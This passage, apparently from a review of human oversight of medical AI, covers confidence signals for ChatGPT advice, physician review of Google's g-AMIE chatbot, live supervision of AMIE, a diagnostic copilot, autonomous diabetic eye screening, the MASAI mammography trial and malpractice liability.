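3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 65% average 80%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, which gives an orange light.

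A red light therefore means that the recommendation looks less reliable than usual, but it may still be more likely right than wrong. If the ratings are accurate, a recommendation with an average of 80% is still right four times out of five. A physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light could make many more errors than she prevented. Orange covers everything from slightly better than usual to almost certain, so she learns little from it without the number.

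#### What the result can mean

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is encouraging, especially since they had already been trained in AI. But the trial tested the stated accuracy and the light together, so the overall difference doesn't show which of them helped.

The 7.6 points are also an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. A warning could help physicians when the advice is wrong but make them doubt it when it is right. Because the two groups were equal in size, the warning's effects on them must add up to 15.2 points. The table shows three combinations that would produce the reported average, and what each would mean in a clinic where only 10% of the advice was wrong.

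| Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is right | Average in the trial | Average with 10% wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |

In the third row, a signal that helps in the trial would lower physicians' average score in the clinic, but it might still be worth having if wrong advice led to much more dangerous mistakes. The abstract reports only the combined score, which is consistent with all three rows.

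The errors may also have been unusually easy for the software to catch. The researchers planted them, so GPT-5.1 was partly rating text it hadn't written. In practice, it would be rating its own mistakes, and a model that has just given a wrong diagnosis may well rate that diagnosis highly. Using two models from other companies reduces this problem, but they can miss the same errors. A hospital would need to know how often such a signal turns red for ChatGPT's own errors before relying on it.

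### What to put on the screen

A display should make the AI's answer quick to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Text and heat maps worked best together in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, so if a written explanation mentions a shadow in the left lung, the display could also mark the shadow on the image. A citation should open at the sentence that establishes the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could also indicate when a source covers the same subject but doesn't establish the answer.

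It might also help to show evidence against the answer. For an X-ray labelled "pneumothorax", the screen could show two typical examples of that condition and two of the most likely alternative. The physician would then choose between diagnoses instead of only checking whether the X-ray resembles the AI's choice. Nobody tested this in the experiments described here, and the results for the ranked list are a reason to test it before using it. The alternatives should probably appear without a ranking at first.

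A coloured warning light needs to come with a number that physicians can interpret. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Then 80% of red lights are correct warnings in a trial where half of the answers are wrong, but only 31% are correct in a clinic where 10% of the answers are wrong. A hospital could display its own figure beside the light, such as "about 3 in 10 answers with this warning were wrong", and update it when the AI or the patients change.

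Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which display works best, as the popularity of text in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues shows. Tests need to report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, include enough wrong answers to measure the effect, and calculate what would happen at the error rate expected in practice. They should also include physicians who see the AI's answer without the added evidence or warnings, to show how much these contribute.

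Some errors will remain because the physician can't tell the right answer from the available information. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, physicians would have been wrong about roughly three quarters of the hardest X-rays, whichever display they used. For such cases, an option to order another test or ask a specialist may be more useful than a longer explanation.

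## g-AMIE: editing a chatbot's diagnosis before the patient sees it

In 2025, Google researchers tested a chatbot that interviews the patient, with a physician joining only afterwards. In the Lahore trials, physicians had instead worked through written cases and chosen whether to consult ChatGPT. Google's chatbot drafts a diagnosis and a plan, but the patient sees neither until the physician approves them. Stutz and Harris (2025) explain in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that diagnosing an individual and planning treatment are regulated activities, so a licensed professional has to approve the results first.

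g-AMIE is a "guardrailed" version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research chatbot for medical conversations. The guardrail is a rule against giving *individualized medical advice*, meaning any diagnosis or plan tailored to the patient.

### From the chat to the draft

g-AMIE consists of three programs, all built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash:

1. The dialogue program asks general questions about the patient's history, then more specific ones to test a provisional list of diagnoses. It ends by summarising what the patient said and inviting corrections and questions.
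2. The guardrail program checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts.
3. The note program turns the finished chat into a medical note and a message to the patient.

It isn't always clear what counts as advice. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 replies from earlier AMIE chats agreed only about 80% of the time. The guardrail program matched the final labels on about 96% of replies.

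In one test scenario, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she said she had vomited something like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. She also asked whether she might have cancer. g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review the chat and send instructions by email.

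### The clinician cockpit

The overseeing physician reviews the case on a screen called the *clinician cockpit*. Ten outpatient physicians helped design it in one-hour video calls. Each described how they use patient records, then spent 20 minutes sketching their own screen. The researchers told them to think of the AI as a resident checking in by text before finishing a visit. All ten wanted access to the full conversation and wanted the case laid out as a SOAP note, a standard format that doctors learn in training. They also wanted to be able to edit every part of the note.

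The finished cockpit contains:

- **The transcript** of the chat, which lets the physician check the note against what the patient said.
- **Subjective:** the patient's symptoms, medical history and medicines.
- **Objective:** measurements and test results. In a text chat, these are limited to what the patient can report, such as a temperature taken at home, and g-AMIE often left this section empty.
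- **Assessment:** the most likely diagnosis, the alternatives and the reasons for each.
- **Plan:** recommended tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up.
- **The patient message,** which explains the assessment and plan in plain language.

After reading and editing, the physician has three options:

| Physician's action | What the patient receives |
|---|---|
| Approve the message as it is | g-AMIE's draft, with possible diagnoses and next steps |
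| Edit the message and approve it | The physician's version |
| Decide that the chat lacks necessary information | A different message, asking for another text consultation |

The physician can't phone the patient, book a blood test or send an ambulance from the cockpit. In interviews after the study, seven overseeing physicians asked for options like these.

### The randomized simulation

A laboratory that develops simulated clinical exams wrote 60 scenarios for patient actors, based on conditions the researchers had chosen. Half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently, and the other half did not. An actor played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers worked by text and were not allowed to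 give individual advice. Each then wrote a note and a patient message.

Twenty more experienced primary care physicians reviewed the drafts in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results, including the notes before and after editing.

| Share of scenarios, except where stated | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
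|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Share of listed warning signs asked about | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first (automated grading) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseeing physician approved the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Raters judged the combined result favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

g-AMIE gave the overseeing physicians better material to work with, but their review didn't reliably improve it.

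### Whether the edits helped

Editing improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in four of 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made it worse in 13 (21.7%), with no change in the other 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Editing improved the human interviewers' diagnoses more often, in 20% of scenarios for the physicians and 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

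Part of this difference is expected, because g-AMIE's lists started out better and left less room for improvement. The researchers also mention regression toward the mean: drafts that score unusually well the first time tend to score lower the second time, even if nobody has made them worse.

The overseeing physicians also had little information that g-AMIE lacked. They had the transcript, which g-AMIE had already used, but no bedside findings to justify an override, and they couldn't question the patient themselves.

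The transcript is enough to catch invented or misremembered details, though. These occurred at similar rates in notes by g-AMIE (12.5%), physicians (21%), and nurse practitioners and physician assistants (14.3%). Some could have affected a diagnosis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. According to the researchers, the overseeing physicians consistently corrected such errors.

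Many other edits only shortened g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians' notes, for example by deleting the reasons for each diagnosis. Physicians also often added more urgent next steps, whether g-AMIE or a clinician had drafted the note. They thought g-AMIE's plan needed a clinically significant edit in half of the scenarios. The edits tended to improve the recommendations for follow-up but worsen the choice of tests.

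In the stomach-pain scenario, the overseeing physician added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood or severe pain. This was a useful safety measure, but it didn't change the diagnosis. The edited message still didn't name the acid-reducing drug or give its dose, while the versions based on the human interviews did both.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of good review. The overseeing physicians released 93% of g-AMIE's messages, but the raters agreed with the physicians' final decision in only half of the scenarios. In another 43%, the raters thought the physician should have sent the original message unchanged or edited it further. Physicians often disagree about wording and next steps, so not all of these decisions were clear mistakes.

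Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, also found that physicians do more than correct errors. Nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by revising a language model's draft. The drafts were generally accurate, and many of the edits adapted them to local practice or patients' expectations. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

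### How much time the review took

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken primary care physicians in an earlier AMIE study. But the figures come from different studies, and typing is probably slower than talking, so g-AMIE could save less time compared with an ordinary visit.

The physicians also found the editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and whoever handles billing. They took longer to review g-AMIE's work than the human interviewers' work, which Stutz and Harris attribute to g-AMIE's wordy notes. Shorter notes would be an easy improvement, provided they kept the details a physician needs to check the diagnosis.

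Good drafts don't always save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content of AI-drafted reports, but the review took as long as before because they were responsible for the whole report and had to check all of it.

### Why the human interviewers were at a disadvantage

The simulation isn't a fair comparison of g-AMIE and clinicians, because the researchers designed the workflow around what an AI does well and the clinicians had no training in it. Primary care physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong, and medical schools teach them to link their questions to possible diagnoses. Having to keep those diagnoses to themselves may have disrupted their interviews. The clinicians also couldn't see, hear or examine the patient.

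The physicians had a median of 4.5 years' experience, compared with eight for the nurse practitioners and six for the physician assistants. This might help explain why the physicians did worse than the other clinicians. Stutz and Harris say that the workflow probably leads to a significant underestimate of clinicians' abilities. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which funded the study.

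These problems matter less for the comparison of g-AMIE's own drafts before and after editing. However, the overseeing physicians were also new to their task and might have edited better with practice. On the other hand, newer models probably make fewer mistakes than Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a reviewer would have fewer errors to correct and could make more good answers worse.

### A physician watching each chat

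Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston later tested AMIE with real patients, under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. At the end of the chat, this version told patients about possible diagnoses that no physician had approved, presenting them as topics to discuss with the doctor.

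Instead, a physician watched each chat live through screen-sharing, with her own camera and microphone off. She had to stop it if:

- someone was at immediate risk of harm
- the interaction seriously distressed the patient
- she saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop.

Afterwards, she spoke to the patient and corrected any errors she had noticed.

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats, and they made remarks to patients in three. In one chat, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when to seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future.

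None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, so the study left out the patients most likely to need a stop. Patients also knew a physician was watching, which may have changed their behavior.

The supervisor's main job was to prevent immediate harm, and she could not easily have caught a wrong diagnosis. AMIE's list lacked the final diagnosis in 10 of 98 cases, but none of the three remarks corrected a diagnosis. For almost half of the patients, the final diagnosis depended on a test that nobody could have done during the chat.

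The physicians at the appointments were better placed to check AMIE's suggestions, because they could examine the patient and open the medical record. They were also supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of their 60 completed surveys, they said they had had no chance to read either. In 57% of the other 44, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) notes that the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved care.

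Live supervision required one physician for the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, and another for the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues call it "resource intensive". Many patients also needed help setting up the video call, and those with only a phone couldn't take part.

### Suggestions while the physician is talking

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the physician conducts the interview and the AI listens. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, the screen showed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider, and updated them as the conversation went on. In the other 120, the AI made suggestions that the physician couldn't see.

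Each physician submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations where the physician could see suggestions and 62.3% of those where they could not. The researchers had chosen difficult cases and banned other aids, such as reference works, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic could be smaller.

As the first section reported, physicians more often gave a wrong AI diagnosis as their first answer when they could see it, although the difference was not statistically significant. The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often their first diagnosis was correct:

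| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| AI wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

The lower row assumes that whenever the physician and the AI were both right, the researchers counted their answers as a match.

Seeing the suggestion raised accuracy by about 18 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 18 when the AI was wrong. Showing suggestions therefore improves the first diagnosis as long as the AI is right more than about half the time. It was right in 62% of these consultations, so the physicians' accuracy rose overall, but they rarely reached the right diagnosis when the AI was wrong.

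The benefit appeared concentrated in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with suggestions. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how often physicians without suggestions got a case wrong. Some cases would have looked hard or easy only by chance, which exaggerates the gain in the hardest group and understates it in the easiest.

Consultations with visible suggestions lasted 364 seconds on average, compared with 329 without. The extra 35 seconds is much less than a separate review would take, but the physician still has to conduct the whole interview.

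### What a physician can catch at each point

| | Review afterwards | Live watching | Suggestions during the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interviews the patient | Chatbot | Chatbot | Physician |
| Can the physician question the patient? | Only by requesting another text chat | Yes, during or right after the chat | Yes, throughout |
| Can she stop a wrong diagnosis from reaching the patient? | Yes | Usually only correct it afterwards | Yes |
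| Physician's time | About 60% of a text consultation | The whole chat, plus a later appointment | The whole consultation, plus about 35 seconds |

A physician who reviews the case afterwards can read at her own pace and compare the note with the transcript, so this arrangement works well for catching errors that are visible in the text. It works less well when the chatbot failed to ask a relevant question. If g-AMIE hadn't asked the woman with stomach pain whether it had missed anything, the overseeing physician might never have learned about the possible bleeding.

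The other weakness is delay. The woman reported a possible emergency during the chat and then had to wait for an email. A live supervisor or a physician conducting the interview could have spoken to her immediately.

A physician who sees the AI's suggestions during the visit has the best chance to gather new evidence, because she can still question or examine the patient before deciding. But the Madrid physicians could ask further questions, and they still often gave the AI's wrong diagnosis. An early suggestion may influence which questions a physician asks, whereas a reviewer receives an interview that is already complete.

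Some services fall between live supervision and later review. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. A system like g-AMIE could save more of the physician's time by leaving routine chats for later review and calling a physician immediately when a patient mentions a warning sign. The chatbot would have to recognise the warning sign, but g-AMIE's interviews covered only 64% of the warning signs listed for the test scenarios.

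## Screening with fewer human checks: eye disease and mammograms

g-AMIE's diagnosis can't reach a patient until a physician approves it. Primary care clinics in the United States already use an eye-screening program that needs no such approval, and a large Swedish trial let one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms. These two systems make the strongest case against requiring a clinician to confirm every classification. Checking takes specialists' time, and where specialists are scarce, some patients go without a test. A check can also lower accuracy, as the first section explained.

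### An eye test in a primary care clinic

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, can cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

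They tested IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. The test in the trial had four steps:

1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each retina. The trial's operators had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training.
2. The software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they aren't, the operator can try again, up to a limit of three attempts.
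3. If the photographs are still inadequate, staff widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more attempts.
4. The program looks for signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines what it finds into a single result for the patient.

Digital Diagnostics promises a result in under a minute on its *LumineticsCore* page. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) gives the wording of the two possible results. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, explains what to do when there is no result.

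| Output | Next step |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Referral to an eye care professional |
| Negative for more than mild retinopathy | Another test in 12 months |
| Image quality insufficient | Immediate retest or referral |

The primary care physician receives the result and advises the patient, but doesn't have to interpret the photographs. Patients with a positive result or no result are examined by an eye specialist if they attend the appointment. After a negative result, nobody checks the AI's answer until the next test.

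### What the 2018 trial measured

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. After the AI test, expert photographers took wider images of the retina and a scan showing its thickness. Readers at a specialist centre graded these without knowing the AI's answer, so the reference diagnosis didn't depend on a clinician's reaction to the AI, whereas in the TREWS study it partly did. Of the 900 people, 819 had both an AI result and a reference diagnosis.

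| | AI positive | AI negative |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198) | 173 | 25 |
| No or mild retinopathy (621) | 65 | 556 |

The published sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity was 90.7%. The specificity differs slightly from the one calculated from the raw counts because the researchers adjusted for having recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes.

Most of the missed cases did not threaten the person's sight. The AI gave a positive result to 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and to 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted people with swelling visible only on the thickness scan.

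Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. These results give reason to doubt that an ophthalmologist's check would catch most of the cases the AI misses, though they don't prove that the AI is better, because the studies involved other patients.

IDx, the company that developed the system, funded the trial. Forty participants had no usable reference diagnosis, and if the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

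### Reaching more patients

A test can find disease only in people who take it, so

share of disease found = share of people tested × sensitivity

If half of people with diabetes saw a specialist who never missed a case of eye disease, the specialist would find 50% of cases. An AI with a sensitivity of 87.2% would find as many by testing 57% of people with diabetes (0.50 / 0.872), and more by testing more people.

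Offering AI screening during a visit people are already making can increase the number who have their eyes examined. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. All of those offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. Requiring a clinician to confirm each result before the patient could have it would remove some of that convenience.

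But patients who test positive also have to attend the specialist appointment. Galindez, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, studied 225 patients screened with LumineticsCore in New Orleans, and 29.8% of those who tested positive missed their appointment. At that rate, the AI would have to test about 82% of people, not 57%, to bring as many cases to a specialist as in the example above.

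On-the-spot screening may also improve follow-up attendance. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* summarises a Johns Hopkins study of 3,745 adults, in which patients referred after AI screening were more likely to see an eye specialist than those referred by a clinician. The researchers used past records from one health system, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the gap.

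### Use and accuracy in practice

Few Americans had taken an autonomous eye test by 2023. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that clinics billed for automated retinal analysis 3,440 times between 2021 and 2023. That was 2.2% of diabetic eye-imaging visits in the claims data and equivalent to about 0.09% of adults with diabetes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, cites the maker's figure that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR. Both reports could be true if many clinics use it rarely or started after 2023.

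The best recent test of IDx-DR's limits is *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), which covered 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs that the software had rejected. Only 63.4% of patients got a result. Staff couldn't obtain images from 10.5%, and the software couldn't analyse the images of another 26.1%.

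In the American trial, 64.7% of participants completed the photographs on the first attempt, almost the same share as in the German study, but retakes and eye drops helped raise the final figure to 96.1%. Much of the difference between the two studies is therefore probably due to the German protocol rather than a worse program. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a service that was more successful than the German one, in which 93.6% of screenings worked and only 1.56% needed eye drops.

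The German version of IDx-DR graded patients as having no, mild, moderate or severe retinopathy. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination through widened pupils, its grade was too high for 41.0% of the patients it could grade and too low for 4.8%. Some of the overgrading would make no difference in the American version, which gives the same negative result for no retinopathy and mild retinopathy.

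Hunfeld and colleagues want physicians to keep supervising the system, particularly because of its false positives. Their data support checking positive results more than negative ones. In 23 of the 26 patients whom the AI undergraded, an ophthalmologist who graded the same photographs also rated the disease as milder than the full examination had shown. The missing evidence may have been outside the photographs, in which case a second look at them wouldn't help.

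### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could select which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. An example in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, shows how such software can outline a possible tumour on the mammogram and score how suspicious it looks.

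An earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that this reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. Standard practice needs 200 readings for every 100 women, so the reduction leaves about 112, which implies that every woman had one reading and about 12 in 100 had a second.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Its main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The first row of the table comes from the earlier analysis.

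| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did.

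The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

*Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. At those sizes, the rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, and finding them sooner could make treatment easier. Some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help show how many fall into each category.

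The MASAI trial gives strong evidence that most mammograms don't need a second radiologist when AI selects which ones need only one reader and supports that reader. It doesn't show that AI can work alone, because a radiologist still read every examination. The trial also tested the risk scores and detection support together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the extra cancers found.

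### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The case for letting AI read mammograms without a radiologist is strongest for the lowest-risk examinations. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI to 13,896 past mammograms, a sample with far more cancers than usual. The AI gave its lowest score to 23.9% of the examinations with a negative result, but to only 3 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

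Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and radiologists would find 600 cancers. If the study's proportions held, leaving the lowest-scoring examinations unread would spare radiologists about 24,000 examinations, or 48,000 readings under double reading, and miss about two of the 600 cancers. The estimate of missed cancers rests on three cases, so the true number could plausibly be as high as six. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how radiologists use the time saved. They might find more than two extra cancers by spending it on difficult mammograms, but the study didn't test that.

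Women with the lowest score also had 23 of the 305 interval cancers. Radiologists hadn't found these at screening either, so removing the radiologists wouldn't necessarily mean missing any more of them, but a low score doesn't mean that a woman is free of cancer.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations flagged by the AI went to a consensus conference. The result supports using AI to choose which mammograms need discussion more than using it to decide which women to call back.

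### When a lighter check is defensible

Screening programmes can keep people involved without having them confirm every AI result. The table compares LumineticsCore and MASAI with an arrangement, described in Retinal Physician, that researchers evaluated for England's diabetic eye screening.

| | AI result negative or low-risk | AI result positive or high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | No human reading; retest in 12 months | Eye specialist examines the patient |
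| English model | Human graders re-read a random 10% | Human graders read all |
| MASAI | One radiologist | Two radiologists |

All three address a narrow question. IDx-DR only determines whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, and each result leads to a fixed next step. Its errors are therefore much easier to define and count than those of g-AMIE, which can give an incomplete history, a wrong diagnosis or a poor plan.

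The error rate also has to be known for each product. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in London. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. A system at the upper end would save little work, because human graders would still have to check most of these people's images. The researchers invited 25 companies, including IDx-DR's maker, which was not among the eight that took part.

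A product's measured error rate can vary with the grading standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* summarises a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease needing referral was 91% under one standard and 68% under another. A clinic needs the figure for the standard it uses to decide whom to refer.

Clinics need a safe way to handle patients whose images the AI can't analyse. In the American trial, 10 of the 33 such patients had more than mild retinopathy, so treating a missing result as negative would be dangerous. Referring these patients is safer but takes specialists' time. If the German hospital had referred everyone without a result and everyone graded moderate or severe, specialists would still have needed to examine 472 of the 875 patients (54%).

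Finally, someone has to follow up the negative results. Retesting patients with the AI each year may find disease it missed earlier, although it may miss the same subtle signs again. Re-reading a sample of the negatives can reveal a problem sooner, but only if the sample is large enough. If a clinic has 500 negative results a year and rechecks 10% of them, it re-reads 50. If 4% of the negatives are wrong, it would expect to find about two missed cases. If that rate doubled, it would expect four, but an increase from two to four could easily be chance. In England, the best of the eight systems would remove about 1.7 million visits a year from the graders' queue, and a 10% sample of those would be large enough to detect even a small change.

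Individual clinics would therefore have to pool their results. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous eye screening improves speed and access but removes the continual feedback that clinicians' readings provide. Having clinicians read a random sample of cases would restore some of that feedback with far fewer readings than checking everyone.

### Other diseases, new equipment and patients' wishes

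IDx-DR looks only for diabetic eye disease, so it can miss other diseases that an eye specialist might notice. The FDA warns in its summary that the system does not screen for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Eleven people in the American trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them got a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The AI also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss.

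These are small numbers, and many of the patients might not otherwise have had their eyes photographed. The danger is greater for patients who stop seeing an eye specialist because they think a negative result means their eyes are healthy. Clinics should tell patients exactly what the test looked for. Re-reading a small random sample wouldn't solve this problem, because the sample would leave out most patients with a rare disease.

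Equipment and software updates can also change how well a system works. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for use with one model of camera. The German hospital also used a second model, and staff could not obtain images from 40% of the 47 patients they tried it on, though those patients may have been harder to photograph. In a Norwegian study, a newer version of the AI used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Despite this apparent improvement, a hospital that installs the update would still need to check how many women the AI sends to a second radiologist.

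Differences between patients can have similar effects. In London, some systems' false-positive rates differed by up to 44 percentage points between groups of patients. In Germany, the AI could grade only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Having a clinician confirm each result might not expose such problems, since few participants in the Marburg experiment noticed even a complete failure of the AI. A programme that compares results across cameras and patient groups is more likely to find them.

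Autonomous screening is harder to reconcile with what patients want. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Rustam, Xie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 patients in the Baltimore area after a different autonomous system had screened them. Ninety-two were satisfied with the screening, but 83 said they would trust AI more if a doctor supervised it, and only 31 thought it could replace a doctor's visit. Sixty-one liked getting results sooner with AI, while 63 preferred screening led by people even if it meant waiting longer. At least 24 must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that many patients want fast results as well as a human check.

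All 100 were already attending eye clinics. People who rarely see an eye specialist might care more about convenience, because they might otherwise not be tested at all. Ninety-four also believed that doctors will always be responsible for the diagnosis, whereas *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Clinics should therefore explain before the test that no doctor will read the photographs if the result is negative. They could also offer a later human reading to patients who want one, without delaying everyone else's result.

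## Who is answerable when a confirmed classification is wrong

The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract for the system's results, which no physician has to sign. With most other medical AI, a clinician signs the final result. A patient harmed by an error in that result may sue the clinician, the hospital, the AI's maker or all three.

### One injury, two ways of causing it

Suppose a 50-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors treat many strokes with t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. Because t-PA can be disastrous if the brain is bleeding, they order a CT scan first. An AI labels the scan "bleed", but a radiologist sees no bleed and overrides the label. She receives t-PA, the bleeding gets worse, and she suffers permanent brain damage.

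Now reverse the AI's answer. It labels the same scan "no bleed", the radiologist confirms the label, and the patient suffers the same injury.

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the physician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. A wrong answer isn't enough to prove a breach, because the standard is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances.

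The radiologist missed the same bleed in both cases, but the other parties' positions differ:

| | AI right, radiologist overrides | AI wrong, radiologist confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Would a careful radiologist have seen the bleed, or looked again after the flag? | Would a careful radiologist have seen the bleed despite the label? |
| Hospital | Did it give her too little time, or keep a system with so many false alarms that staff ignored it? | Did it choose software that didn't suit its patients, or overlook signs that it was failing? |
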